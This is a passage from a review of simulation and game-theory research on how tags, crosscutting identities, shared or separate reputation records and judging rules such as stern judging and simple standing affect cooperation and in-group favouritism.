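Under the first two schemes, universal cooperators were the most common type when c was less than about 40 percent of b, and ethnocentric agents were most common when it was higher. Under the third scheme, ethnocentric agents were most common at all but the two highest values of c, where selfish agents were. But the borders between groups had almost disappeared under this scheme because nearly all agents shared some ancestry, so ethnocentric agents had few outsiders to refuse and probably helped most of their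 neighbours.

Mixed descent alone did not produce the universal cooperators. They never dominated when Mouri and Shultz replaced mating with cloning, banned mating between groups, or let neighbours mate regardless of whether either would help. The last result agrees with Lima and colleagues' finding that mating with non-relatives did little for universal cooperators.

Universal cooperators gained access to more mates because they could have offspring with any neighbour, whereas two ethnocentric agents from different groups could not have offspring together. In the payoff condition, this access raises s, the value of the later consequences of helping. Other crosscutting identities would need to offer a similar reward to have the same effect.

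Local diversity increases this reward. When offspring took one parent's tag, the number of borders between groups had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of universal cooperators. Mouri and Shultz suggest that each increases the other, because borders limit the choice of mates for ethnocentric agents and the children of universal cooperators create more borders.

They also report more cooperation with universal cooperators, when c was 20 percent of b, than with ethnocentric agents, when c was 60 percent of b. This comparison is weak because helpers gave up only a third as much in the first case. Across all values of c, cooperation was highest when agents could mate only within their own group.

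### Interests that line up with party

Traits that agents copy from each other may not stay crosscutting. James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, argued that a republic with many interests would be hard for any one faction to dominate. Kawakatsu, Lelkes and colleagues tested this idea in *Interindividual cooperation mediated by partisanship complicates Madison’s cure for “mischiefs of faction”* (2021) by adding opinions and political parties to the model of Tarnita and colleagues.

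Each of 40 agents cares about some of the issues and takes a liberal or conservative position on each. Two agents play one donation game for every issue they both care about. An agent may help everyone, nobody, only those who agree with it on that issue, or only those who disagree. Each agent also belongs permanently to one of two parties, which doesn't affect whom it helps. Partisan bias p is the chance that an agent refuses to learn from a member of the other party, and also the chance that it adopts its own party's positions when it takes up new issues by itself.

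Without partisan bias, cooperation increased when there were more issues to choose from and when each agent cared about fewer of them. The second effect was stronger. Both changes leave some issues unclaimed, so cooperators can gather on those issues, away from selfish agents. Opinions within each party also became more varied, which supports Madison's argument.

Stronger bias aligned opinions with party and drove the two parties apart. The change was steepest between p = 0.75 and p = 1, so even a little learning across party lines kept the population much less divided. The parties split even when there were many issues, because opinions on all of them came to follow party.

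At p = 1, cooperation also rose if agents rarely explored new issues, and universal cooperators became more common. By then agents mostly met others who agreed with them, so it hardly mattered how they would have treated those who disagreed. These universal cooperators resemble those in the early rounds of the standard model, before patches of different colours meet, so their numbers are not evidence that agents help members of other groups.

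### Agents that bridge groups

Mäs and colleagues asked how many people with crosscutting traits it takes to hold a divided team together. They simulated teams of 20 members with three traits, each with two equally common values. Members prefer to talk to similar members, and they adopt arguments from those they talk to. Each member's opinion is the average of the last few arguments it adopted.

Every team whose traits were less than perfectly aligned eventually agreed. In one team, where the correlation between traits was 0.8, three members shared traits with both sides. The team had split into two camps with opposite opinions after 705 conversations, but reached full agreement after 46,700. Lasting splits occurred only when the traits were perfectly aligned, members strongly preferred similar partners, and opinions already differed between the two sides.

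The eventual agreement follows largely from the assumptions. Members can adopt arguments but never react against them, so any remaining contact eventually closes the gap. Flache and Mäs (2008), in *How to get the timing right*, used a model in which people come to dislike those who are very different and move their opinions away from them. Aligned traits could then split a team even if opinions were initially unrelated to those traits. This effect largely disappeared if similar members first reached agreement in separate subgroups, which merged only afterwards.

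These simulations model opinions, which agents can adopt without giving anything up. In a donation game, an agent that bridges two groups loses c each time it helps a member of either group, and it gains only if enough members of both help it in return. If members help only agents who match them on every dimension, both groups refuse to help it. The simulations therefore suggest how crosscutting ties can spread ideas, but not that such ties can sustain help that lowers the helper's payoff.

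### When one trait predicts conduct best

Crosscutting identities may also fail because agents learn which trait best predicts how others behave and ignore the rest. In the two-trait example, an agent that relies only on colour helps half the population, whether or not shape crosscuts colour.

Hales and Edmonds's results support this objection, because most of their agents came to ignore ethnicity and rely on culture, which indicated who would help. Hales and Edmonds also cite experiments by Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides in which people quickly stopped categorising others by race when other noticeable signs of group membership were available. Agents can thus stop discriminating by one trait when they rely on another, but they still favour an in-group.

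Agents may even rely on a visible trait instead of conduct they could observe directly. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Six players repeatedly paired up to row boats across a river, and each pair did best if both rowed properly. Players were purple or teal, and each had a badge that identified it throughout an episode. In the biased training populations, colour correlated with how well players rowed.

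In the accompanying mathematical model, agents earn less when they ignore how others behave. If there are eight rounds and half of the partners of the chosen colour cooperate, an agent that always picks partners by colour and keeps cooperating with them earns 12 points on average. One that starts the same way but leaves uncooperative partners earns 21, and one that also watches how everyone else behaves earns 22.5. Even so, all the learning programs relied substantially on colour.

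The experiment shows that agents may keep using a convenient trait when better evidence is available. Programs discriminated less if they had a form of memory or were trained in less biased populations, but every type still showed substantial bias after training in a biased population. The experiment does not show how agents choose between several lasting group traits, because colour was the only one and badges changed with every episode. The game was also milder than the donation game, since a player with a cooperative partner gained nothing by slacking.

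## Personal reputations that cross group lines

An agent that knows how a partner has behaved does not need to rely on the partner's tag. De and colleagues' tit-for-tat players knew this only about agents they had already met. A personal reputation is a record or opinion of one agent's past conduct that others consult when deciding whether to help it, so it also works between strangers.

If all groups use the same records, an agent that refuses to help a deserving outsider can lose help from everyone, including its own group. Favouritism then stops being an advantage, and conditional cooperators usually win. If each group keeps its own records, favouritism can return even among agents that ignore tags.

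### How indirect reciprocity works

Suppose agent A has a chance to help agent B. An observer sees what A does, judges it by a fixed rule and records A as being in good or bad standing. Later, agent C, which has never met A, has a chance to help A. C checks the record and helps only if A is in good standing. Any reward for helping B therefore comes from C, which is why theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

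The observer also judges C. If C refuses to cooperate with A because A is in bad standing, the rule must specify whether C's own standing falls. The three best-known rules differ only in how they score dealings with agents in bad standing.

| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a partner in good standing | good | good | good |
| Refused a partner in good standing | bad | bad | bad |
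| Helped a partner in bad standing | good | good | bad |
| Refused a partner in bad standing | bad | good | good |

Under image scoring, an agent's reputation depends only on whether it helps, so a conditional cooperator loses standing when it refuses to help a selfish agent. Universal cooperators avoid this loss and can replace conditional cooperators, which leaves nobody to refuse selfish agents. Simple standing and stern judging both allow justified refusals. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated competition between groups with different rules, and stern judging won. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since punishment is certain but one correct act restores an agent's good standing.

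In these models, an agent has on average one chance to receive help between two of its own decisions. When everyone uses the same record, a good verdict is therefore worth about b, or 3 points with the usual values. This is s in the payoff condition, the value of the later consequences of helping, and it is well above the 1 point an agent gives up to help. The value is the same when the recipient is an outsider, so an ethnocentric agent loses about 2 points whenever it refuses to help an outsider in good standing.

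### Favouritism without prejudice

Nakamura and Masuda modelled groups that each keep their own records of reputation. They divided a very large population into M equal groups, and a helper and its potential recipient belong to the same group with probability θ. Each group has one observer, who judges every agent in the population and shares the verdicts with the group's members. All observers use the same rule, but each records the wrong verdict with a small probability μ. Agents consult their own group's record and ignore tags, so they don't deliberately favour their own group.

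Suppose the blue group's observer wrongly lists a red agent as bad. Another red agent then helps the first, because the red record lists the first as good. Under stern judging, the red observer approves, but the blue observer sees someone helping a bad agent and lists the helper as bad too. The blue record now has two mistakes, and each leads to further misjudgements. However rare the original errors are, the blue record of red agents eventually becomes no more accurate than chance. Each group's record of its own members stays accurate, because members act on the same record that their observer uses to judge them.

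Under stern judging, agents help insiders with probability 1 − μ, where μ is the error rate, and outsiders with probability 1/2. The gap is 1/2 − μ, whatever the mixing rate. With a 1 percent error rate, agents help 99 percent of insiders and 50 percent of outsiders.

Simple standing limits the damage because it approves of helping anyone, so both observers in the example list the red helper as good. Observers disagree only when an agent refuses to help someone whom its own group lists as bad and another group lists as good, which is rare while most agents are in good standing. Insiders then receive help more often than outsiders by about μ/θ, or 4 percentage points if errors occur 1 percent of the time and a quarter of encounters are within groups.

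Earlier work had traced favouritism in such models to double standards, such as approving of help given to insiders but not to outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda showed that a single standard can also produce it. Someone who saw only how often agents help insiders and outsiders could easily mistake a record-keeping problem for prejudice.

### Four groups with separate records

The results below come from Nakamura and Masuda's formulas for a population in which everyone is a conditional cooperator. They assume four groups whose members meet at random (θ = 1/4), b = 3, c = 1 and a 1 percent error rate. The last row shows the values of b/c at which neither universal cooperators nor selfish agents can invade.

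| | Stern judging, separate records | Simple standing, separate records | Either rule, one shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help within groups | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Help between groups | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Help overall | 62% | 96% | 99% |
| Stable when b/c is | above 2.5 | between 1 and 1.33 | above about 1 |

At b/c = 3, stern judging with separate records is stable by a narrow margin. A selfish agent is in good standing 37.5 percent of the time, because many outsiders have a bad record and refusing to help them counts as correct. With one chance to give help and one to receive it per round, a conditional cooperator earns about 1.25 points and a selfish agent about 1.13.

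Nakamura and Masuda did not test ethnocentric agents, but their approximations can be used to estimate how such agents would do. An agent that refuses to help an outsider in good standing saves 1 point. It also gets a bad reputation in its own group and the outsider's group, which together supply half of its potential helpers, so it loses 1.5 points of expected help. The other two groups are equally likely to have the outsider recorded as good or bad, so on average the agent's standing there does not change. Ethnocentric agents would therefore do worse than conditional cooperators.

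By the same estimate, however, an agent that refuses an insider in good standing loses only 0.75 points of expected help, because only its own group reliably disapproves. Agents that could see tags would do slightly better by helping only outsiders in good standing. The stability in the table therefore holds against agents that treat everyone alike, but not against every strategy that uses tags.

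Simple standing produces far more help between groups, but universal cooperators can invade at b/c = 3. A conditional cooperator saves 1 point when it refuses to help an agent its own group lists as bad. But the other three groups usually list that agent as good, and they supply three quarters of the refuser's potential helpers, so the refuser loses 2.25 points of expected help. Universal cooperators avoid this loss, but such cases are rare, so they gain only about 0.05 points per round.

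Universal cooperators can invade without causing a collapse. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, found that with many groups, simple standing leads to a stable mixture of conditional and universal cooperators. This mixture is better for reducing favouritism than the stable population under stern judging, in which agents refuse to cooperate with half of all outsiders.

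### More groups and less contact

Under stern judging, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the number of separate records grows. When partners meet at random, Nakamura and Masuda's condition is b/c > (M + 1)/2, where M is the number of groups. Two groups need a ratio above 1.5, four need 2.5 and ten need 5.5. Kessinger and colleagues found the same trend in a model where agents also sometimes fail to help when they intend to. With b/c = 2, cooperation under stern judging fell from 93 percent with one group to 71 percent with two, and adding more groups eventually made it unstable. Simple standing could sustain cooperation with any number of groups.

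More interaction within groups can compensate for separate reputation records. With a very large number of groups, the condition for stern judging becomes θ > c/b, so at b/c = 3 more than a third of encounters must be within groups. Kessinger and colleagues found that strong insularity could preserve cooperation among as many as five groups at b/c = 2. By Nakamura and Masuda's formula, about 45 percent of encounters must be within groups in that case, compared with 20 percent under random mixing.

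Insularity also tends to increase by itself. Kessinger and colleagues found that, unless encounters with outsiders offer larger rewards, a more insular mutant can always invade because it more often meets agents that share its group's opinions. Separate records can therefore reduce both help and contact between groups.

### Competition between judging rules

Kessinger and colleagues also let agents move to more successful groups, where they adopt the new group's rule and records. They compared the three rules in the table with shunning, which gives a bad standing to any agent who deals with a bad agent, whether or not they help. When two groups used the same rule, the larger one usually took over, because its members held the same opinions as more of the population and gave less unreturned help.

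When groups used different rules, stern judging could usually win even if it started in the minority. When one of two equal groups used stern judging and the other used simple standing, the simple-standing group rated 83 percent of the stern judgers as good, while the stern judgers rated only 75 percent of the simple-standing group as good. Stern judgers therefore received more help from the other group than they gave, much as ethnocentric agents do at group borders on the standard grid.

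So the rule that spreads most easily also produces the most favouritism between groups with separate records. In this model the favouritism is temporary, because everyone ends up in one group with one record. It could last much longer where agents cannot change groups. Nakamura and Masuda kept membership fixed and let some groups use stern judging and others simple standing. As more groups used stern judging, cooperation fell and bias rose in all groups. Members of stern-judging groups earned more when b/c was 2, but when it was 6 the more common rule tended to have the advantage.

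Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, reached a different conclusion about which rule wins. In their model, each agent forms its own opinion of everyone else, and even members of the same group do not share a record. An agent's strategy consists of a rule for judging others and a rule for deciding whom to help. Both rules can take into account the standing of the helper as well as the recipient, which gives 2,080 distinct strategies. They used a supercomputer to run about 550 million simulations, each with a million donation games, to find which strategies could replace which.

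In a single population of 50 agents, average cooperation stayed below 20 percent. Some judging rules could displace selfish agents, but universal cooperators then spread by chance and selfish agents replaced them. In a population divided into many groups of 50, where agents imitated mostly within their group and occasionally outside it, cooperation was almost complete over a wide range of settings. A few selfish groups survived, which prevented universal cooperators from taking over.

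Under the most successful strategy, L1, agents who help are always judged good, and agents who refuse are judged bad unless they were in good standing and refused someone in bad standing. L1 closely resembles simple standing, but an agent in bad standing cannot regain good standing by refusing another bad agent. This difference matters when most agents are selfish, because simple standing then gives many of them good standing for refusing one another.

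Murase and Hilbe attribute the difference from Kessinger and colleagues' result to how agents form opinions. Stern judging works well when opinions are fully synchronised, but disagreements between individuals multiply under it and can destroy cooperation. L1 limits these disagreements because everyone approves when a good agent helps, whatever they think of the recipient. But the agents in Murase and Hilbe's model play only within their own groups, so the high rate of cooperation is not evidence that L1 would lead them to help outsiders.

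### Paying for a shared judge

One way to keep opinions synchronised is to appoint a public judge. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, calculated how much agents would pay for a judge that can only observe, judge and announce each agent's standing. In their basic case, agents without such a judge rely on private opinions and use stern judging. Each agent is then equally likely to be seen as good or bad, selfish agents take over, and nobody earns anything.

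With one public judge that makes errors at rate u, each agent earns (b − c)(1 − u) per round. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1 percent error rate, this is 1.98 points, which is the most an agent would give up to have the judge. The four groups with separate records already earn about 1.25 points per round under stern judging, so a shared judge would add only about 0.74. Kessinger and Plotkin found that groups that cooperate internally always have less to gain from a shared judge than a population that would otherwise be selfish. Keeping separate records can therefore weaken support for a shared judge, which would end favouritism.

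Agents may try to benefit from the judge without paying the tax. In the model, the judge audits agents and announces a bad standing for anyone caught evading it. Others then refuse to help the evader, and they lose nothing by refusing. Conditional cooperators gain nothing by evading if the chance of an audit exceeds the tax as a share of the maximum they would pay. If the tax is a tenth of that maximum, the chance of an audit must exceed one in ten.

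The judge may also take bribes. Suppose 1,000 agents each pay a tenth of the maximum tax, which gives a single judge a salary of 198 points per round. A judge caught taking a bribe loses that salary. A selfish agent could pay no tax, help nobody and bribe the judge every round for a good standing. This strategy is unprofitable if the judge demands a bribe of at least 1.22 points, which requires inspectors to catch a corrupt judge in at least about 0.6 percent of rounds. If the tax were a hundredth of the maximum, the salary would be a tenth as large, and inspectors would have to catch the judge in about 5.3 percent of rounds. A lower salary therefore makes the judge easier to corrupt, and groups that value the judge less are likely to pay less.

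The model assumes that the judge already exists, so it does not explain how rival groups would agree to appoint one. Groups that keep separate records usually gain by becoming more insular, but if they share a single record kept by the judge, they gain from more contact whenever encounters with outsiders are more rewarding than encounters within the group.

### Shared records when agents can see tags

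Agents may discriminate by group even when they share a record of reputations. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent minority, with public reputations and visible group membership. Agents could consider both a partner's reputation and its group, and the judging rule could treat encounters within and between groups differently. They tested all 65,536 combinations of a judging rule and one strategy for each group, with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5 and error rates of 1 percent.

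In the model, when one whole group ignored tags, the other could not stably discriminate by them. A selfish majority kept the minority from sustaining cooperation even among its own members, but a selfish minority did not prevent the majority from cooperating. This is probably because a good reputation with the minority brings help from only a tenth of the population. At b = 5 and c = 1, that help is worth 0.5 points on average, less than the 1 point that helping costs.

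Sharing a record did not guarantee fairness, which Smit and Santos measured by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's. Some rules that treated the groups differently led to a stable outcome in which the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. The combinations of rules with the highest cooperation and fairness used either simple standing or stern judging for encounters within groups, and either of those two rules, not necessarily the same one, for encounters between groups.

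Cooperation could also remain high if agents used simple standing or stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. This combination could be useful where groups know little about outsiders' reputations, because image scoring only requires an observer to know what the agent did. However, cooperation collapsed when agents used image scoring within groups.

Smit and Santos also tested whether agents could reach a stable outcome by learning. They simulated 50 agents, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, that learned by trial and error from their own payoffs. They raised b/c to 10 and ran the simulation 50 times, with 250,000 encounters per run. Several rules that could support fair cooperation in theory produced less cooperation, less fairness or both. Stern judging and its close variants came close to the predicted results. At lower values of b/c, however, success depended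 heavily on how many agents began by ignoring tags and helping only those in good standing.

Stern judging is therefore the most reliable of these rules for learning agents that share a record, but it produces the strongest favouritism when each group keeps its own. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* likewise reports that favouritism is strongest under stern judging when agents also judge others by their group.

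### Records, standards or both

The groups in Nakamura and Masuda's model all judge by the same standard, but they favour insiders because they keep separate records. Favouritism can also arise when groups see the same conduct but judge it differently. Nakamura and Masuda describe a model by Uchida and Sigmund in which some agents use simple standing and others use stern judging. When someone helps an agent in bad standing, users of simple standing approve and stern judgers disapprove. Stern judgers therefore rate users of simple standing as bad more often than they do one another, and so favour their own group.

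Agents must also agree on what an entry in the record means. In an experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language model agents exchanged reputations as ones and zeros. Cooperation dropped sharply when they had no shared convention about which number meant a good reputation.

Groups therefore generally need to share both records and a standard for judging them if they are to help outsiders nearly as much as insiders. The standard also must not reward favouritism, which some of Smit and Santos's rules did. Simple standing is a partial exception, since groups that all use it can keep separate records and still show little bias, provided errors are rare and enough encounters are within groups.

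Which standard works best depends on how well groups can share their records. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) evaluated 1,048,576 combinations of a strategy and a judging rule across a wide range of two-player dilemmas, including the snowdrift game, with reputations shared by the whole population. In the most stable cooperative combinations, agents help partners in good standing and refuse those in bad standing when their own standing is good, and the rule approves of exactly what the strategy requires. Stern judging meets this test when paired with conditional cooperation. Simple standing fails it because it approves of helping bad agents, which conditional cooperators refuse to do.

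Leniency becomes an advantage when opinions differ. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) models a population that forms public reputations by averaging private opinions. It examines eight rules known to sustain cooperation when everyone shares one record, including simple standing, stern judging and L1. Only the four that approve when a good agent helps a bad one kept cooperation stable against errors, and stern judging was not among them. Groups that average their members' opinions would therefore do better with a lenient rule, although stern judging can work when a single public judge assigns reputations.

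## Group reputations, stereotypes and competing loyalties

Agents often know nothing about an outsider except its group. They may then rely on a group reputation, a single judgement that covers every member. An agent with a good personal record gets no credit for it from outsiders who see only its group. Help between groups can still survive if an agent's own group judges it badly for refusing to help outsiders. If the group excuses such refusals, favouritism is stable.

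### Personal records for insiders, one record for outsiders

*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models infinitely many groups, each of infinite size. In each round, one agent has a chance to help another, which belongs to the same group with probability θ. Agents know the personal reputation of insiders, but they know only whether an outsider's group is in good or bad standing. Observers make three kinds of judgement, each with its own rule.

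| The agent dealt with | Who judges | What the judgement changes |
|---|---|---|
| An insider | Its own group | The agent's personal reputation |
| An outsider | Its own group | The agent's personal reputation |
| An outsider | Other groups | The reputation of the agent's whole group |

There are 16 rules that judge an agent by its action and the recipient's standing, so there are 16³ = 4,096 combinations of three rules. Masuda tested each combination with 16 strategies, which could treat insiders and outsiders differently.

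Selfishness was stable under every combination. Masuda also found 588 stable pairs of a strategy and a combination of rules in which agents earned something, counting mirror images once. He then tested whether an entire group could do better by switching strategy. In 270 of the pairs that passed this test, agents always helped insiders. The table shows how these agents treat outsiders and what they earn per round if b = 3, c = 1 and half of encounters are within groups.

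| Outcome | Help for outsiders | Points per round | Stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 | 18 |
| Partial favouritism | 50% | 1.5 | 12 |
| Complete favouritism | 0% | 1 | 240 |

The last column does not show how likely each outcome is. Many of the 240 pairs differ only in how observers would judge acts that almost never occur, and Masuda did not simulate how populations change over time.

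No combination of rules supports more than one of these outcomes. If all three judgements must follow the same rule, the only alternative to selfishness is full cooperation, which requires simple standing or stern judging.

### How a group's good name rewards help for outsiders

Suppose everyone cooperates fully and one agent refuses to help an outsider whose group is in good standing. The agent saves c, but its own group now lists it as bad. It loses b if its next potential helper is an insider, which happens with probability θ. Helping outsiders therefore leaves the agent better off if bθ > c, the same condition as for stern judging when very many groups keep separate records.

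In the payoff condition, s is then bθ, all of it from insiders. The group's reputation doesn't enter the calculation, because one agent hardly affects the reputation of a very large group. More contact with outsiders weakens the incentive, because the insiders who know the agent's record make up a smaller share of its potential helpers.

When a whole group stops helping outsiders, its members save c at each such encounter, but the group's reputation suffers and they lose b each time another group refuses to help them. The group ends up worse off whenever b exceeds c. Masuda suggests that this is why members watch how others in their group treat outsiders, even though a fellow member's refusal to help an outsider does them no direct harm. But the agents in his model do not choose whether to watch, so the model shows that a group benefits from this watching, but not how it would begin.

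### Why a double standard sustains favouritism

Suppose agents lose their good standing for refusing a deserving insider, but not for refusing an outsider. An agent that helps an outsider gives up c and gains nothing with its own group. A whole group that starts helping outsiders does no better, because other groups refuse all outsiders whatever their reputation. Masuda concludes that observers must also start to disapprove of agents who refuse outsiders, because advising agents to be kinder is not enough.

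Removing only part of the double standard is not enough either. If each group judges its own members by the same rule regardless of whom they deal with, complete favouritism is no longer stable, but partial favouritism can be. It arises when other groups use image scoring or shunning. A group that refuses to help a group with a bad reputation then gets a bad reputation itself. Bad reputations spread from group to group this way, and each group is in good standing only half of the time.

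Groups can use different rules for insiders and outsiders without favouring insiders. Only 2 of the 18 fully cooperative pairs apply one rule throughout. In some others, a group judges conduct towards insiders by simple standing and conduct towards outsiders by shunning. But in all 18, an agent loses its good standing if it refuses to cooperate with an outsider from a group in good standing.

Smit and Santos reached a similar result in a model where everyone shared the same view of each agent's reputation. Cooperation remained high when agents used shunning between groups, as long as they used simple standing or stern judging within them. It was lower when agents used shunning within groups as well, because they then had fewer ways to regain a good reputation. The double standard that sustains favouritism is the one that excuses refusing to help deserving outsiders.

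### Whether people judge insiders and outsiders differently

In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) tested for double standards in a preregistered online experiment with 604 Japanese participants. They divided participants into two groups by their taste in paintings. Each participant read 16 scenarios in which one person did or did not give money to another, and rated the potential giver from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). The scenarios varied both people's groups and whether the recipient had always or never given money in the past.

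Tateishi and Imada expected participants to pay more attention to the recipient's record when both people were insiders than when both were outsiders. They found this only in ratings of people who gave, where the record's effect was 6 points larger for insiders (95 percent credible interval 3.3 to 8.8). In ratings of people who refused, the difference was about 1 point and could easily have been zero. Participants rated a refusal about 16 points lower when the recipient had a good record rather than a bad one.

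These results give little support to the idea that people stop caring about unjustified refusals outside their own group. However, the main comparison was between pairs of insiders and pairs of outsiders. Masuda's double standard concerns an insider who refuses an outsider, and Tateishi and Imada report no separate estimate of how the recipient's record affected ratings of such refusals. Masuda cites an experiment closer to this case, in which Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr found that people in Papua New Guinea punished members of their own group more for wronging another member than for wronging an outsider.

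The ratings also may not predict behaviour. When Tateishi and Imada asked participants whom they would give money to, participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. This contradicts the participants' own ratings, and Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for it. They also used a different statistical method from the one they had preregistered. The groups in the study had no shared history, so real rivals may judge each other more harshly.

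### When agents stereotype insiders too

Masuda's agents judge insiders as individuals, so a good personal reputation still has value. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* examines agents that may judge anyone by group, including members of their own. An observer judges one random member of each group and applies that judgement to the whole group. Conditional cooperators use this stereotype in a fraction p of their decisions and personal reputations in the rest.

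With two equal groups, b = 3, c = 1 and stern judging, conditional cooperators that never stereotyped could hold off selfish agents. At p = 0.67 they no longer could, even when all agents agreed on reputations, and selfishness was the only stable outcome. An agent's help rarely affects its group's reputation, so the agent has little reason to help.

Stereotyping can spread despite this danger because looking up a personal record takes effort. If it takes enough effort, agents that stereotype replace those that check individual records, and selfish agents then replace the stereotypers. Stereotyping is also hard to reverse. In one case, as checking became easier, agents kept using stereotypes in about 85 percent of decisions until checking took about a third as much effort as helping, and then they stopped stereotyping altogether.

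Stereotypes can increase cooperation if agents share them more widely than they share personal reputations. Stereotypes are less accurate, but they reduce the disagreements that make conditional cooperators refuse to help one another. This result assumes that conditional cooperators never turn selfish, so it does not rule out selfish agents replacing them.

### Why stereotypes about large groups turn negative

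Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, studied agents that rely on their own experience of a group instead of its reputation with others. Each agent repeatedly meets n members of another group, and its chance of helping one of them depends on how many of the n helped it in the previous round. This resembles the group-based tit-for-tat in De and colleagues' model, except that agents respond to a group's average behaviour rather than only to the last member they met.

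Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype positive if agents help members of the group more than half of the time. Stereotypes remained positive in groups of up to about 10 members when the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up, and in groups of up to about 50 when the recipient gained twenty times as much. In larger groups, a selfish member has little effect on the group's average, so the other members bear most of the penalty for its behaviour.

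Agents often became pessimistic, following rules that led them to give less help than they received, even when stereotypes were positive. The populations alternated between periods when everybody helped and periods when nobody did. The rules that survived the helpful periods were only slightly generous, while those that survived the selfish periods were strongly pessimistic. The average rule could therefore be pessimistic even if the helpful periods lasted longer.

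In another version of the model, agents could also remember some partners as individuals. As remembering became more costly, they knew fewer partners individually and sorted the rest into broader groups. Stewart and Raihani then halved the benefit of helping, from five times the cost to two and a half, without letting agents redraw these groups. When the cost of remembering was moderate, positive stereotypes turned negative. Stewart and Raihani suggest helping people adapt their categories, since it may not be necessary to discourage stereotyping altogether.

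### Prejudice that spreads by copying

In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018) gave both insiders and outsiders personal reputations, but let prejudice distort how agents saw outsiders. They simulated 100 agents, usually divided into five equal populations by a fixed trait. Each agent had a prejudice level between 0 and 1, and its in-group consisted of agents with the same trait and prejudice level.

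Reputations range from −5 to +5. An agent with prejudice level α multiplies an outsider's reputation by 1 − α before comparing it with its own. Most agents evolved to help only those whose reputation was at least as good as their own. A fully prejudiced agent (α = 1) counts every outsider's reputation as zero, so under this rule it refuses all outsiders once its own reputation is positive. Its group accepts the discounted reputation as a valid reason to refuse, so its standing there does not fall.

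All agents started without prejudice, and occasional mutations introduced it. When agents could also evolve how often they met and copied insiders, prejudice became established within 10,000 generations. Prejudiced agents kept what they would have given up to help outsiders and still received help from their own group.

Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents met and copied insiders. The same level of cooperation, about 70 percent, could occur with very different amounts of prejudice.

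| Encounters within the in-group | Copying within the in-group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

Frequent encounters with outsiders reduced prejudice because agents then depended on outsiders for help. Outsiders did not excuse refusals to help them as an agent's own group did, so refusing now lowered an agent's payoff. In the payoff condition, contact reduced prejudice here by raising s.

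Copying from the whole population also reduced prejudice, even when agents mostly met insiders, and it increased cooperation. All members of an in-group have the same prejudice level, so an agent that copies only insiders can become less prejudiced only through mutation. More encounters within the in-group generally increased both cooperation and prejudice.

Wider copying helped prejudice spread when the populations were unequal in size. With a 90–10 split and half of all copying within the in-group, prejudice spread quickly through the minority, and it then reached the majority through copying across the whole population. This did not happen when the two populations were equal.

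Prejudice was hard to reverse once everyone had it. It declined only when about 90 percent of encounters were with outsiders, and declined further when there were more populations. Unprejudiced agents with different traits counted as outsiders to one another but still helped each other, so a greater variety of traits gave the first few unprejudiced agents more partners.

The judging rule in these simulations already contains the double standard that excuses prejudice, so they do not show that reputations alone create it. Helpers also gave up 70 percent as much as recipients gained, and Whitaker and colleagues expect less prejudice when helpers give up less.

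### Stereotypes attached to strategies

Agents may also form impressions of a strategy instead of a fixed group. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which everyone except a rare newcomer uses the same strategy. In some decisions, the newcomer ignores its partner's personal reputation and relies on the common strategy's overall reputation.

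Without stereotyping, 25 cooperative pairs of a strategy and a judging rule were stable. The number rose to 44 when newcomers stereotyped in a fifth of their decisions and to 60 when they always did. Eight of the additional pairs supported nearly full cooperation. They used the same judging rules as the eight best-known cooperative pairs but differed only in whether an agent in bad standing helps another agent in bad standing.

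The additional pairs could already resist selfish agents, and had been unstable only because other cooperative strategies did slightly better. This result therefore does not show that stereotyping protects cooperation from selfish agents. Only newcomers stereotype in the model, so stereotyping can add stability only by making newcomers less successful. The model also has no groups, so it cannot show whether such stereotypes reduce favouritism.

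### Loyalty to a small group or a larger one

People can belong to a small group and to a larger one that contains it, and behaviour that earns a good reputation in one may harm the other. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, modelled this conflict with several local groups of equal size. Each agent can contribute to a local good that benefits its own group, contribute to a global good that benefits everyone, or keep its contribution. Each agent then meets a random member of its local group and decides whether to help them, and can base this decision on that member's past conduct.

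Reputation could protect either kind of contribution from a lone selfish agent, provided agents aided only those that both contributed and gave aid. But local contributors could displace global ones. In an example with five groups, an agent gives up 1 point for each contribution it makes. A contribution to the global good produces 3 points in total, and a contribution to the local good produces 2.

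| | Received by one local group, per member | Received by the other groups, per member |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes globally | 3 | 3 |
| One group switches to its local good | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Every group switches | 2 | 2 |

The group that switches still benefits from the other groups' global contributions, and its members still help each other. Every group has the same reason to switch, but if they all do, they all end up worse off. With *a* groups, a group gains by switching when the local benefit exceeds the global benefit divided by *a*, so global cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the number of groups grows.

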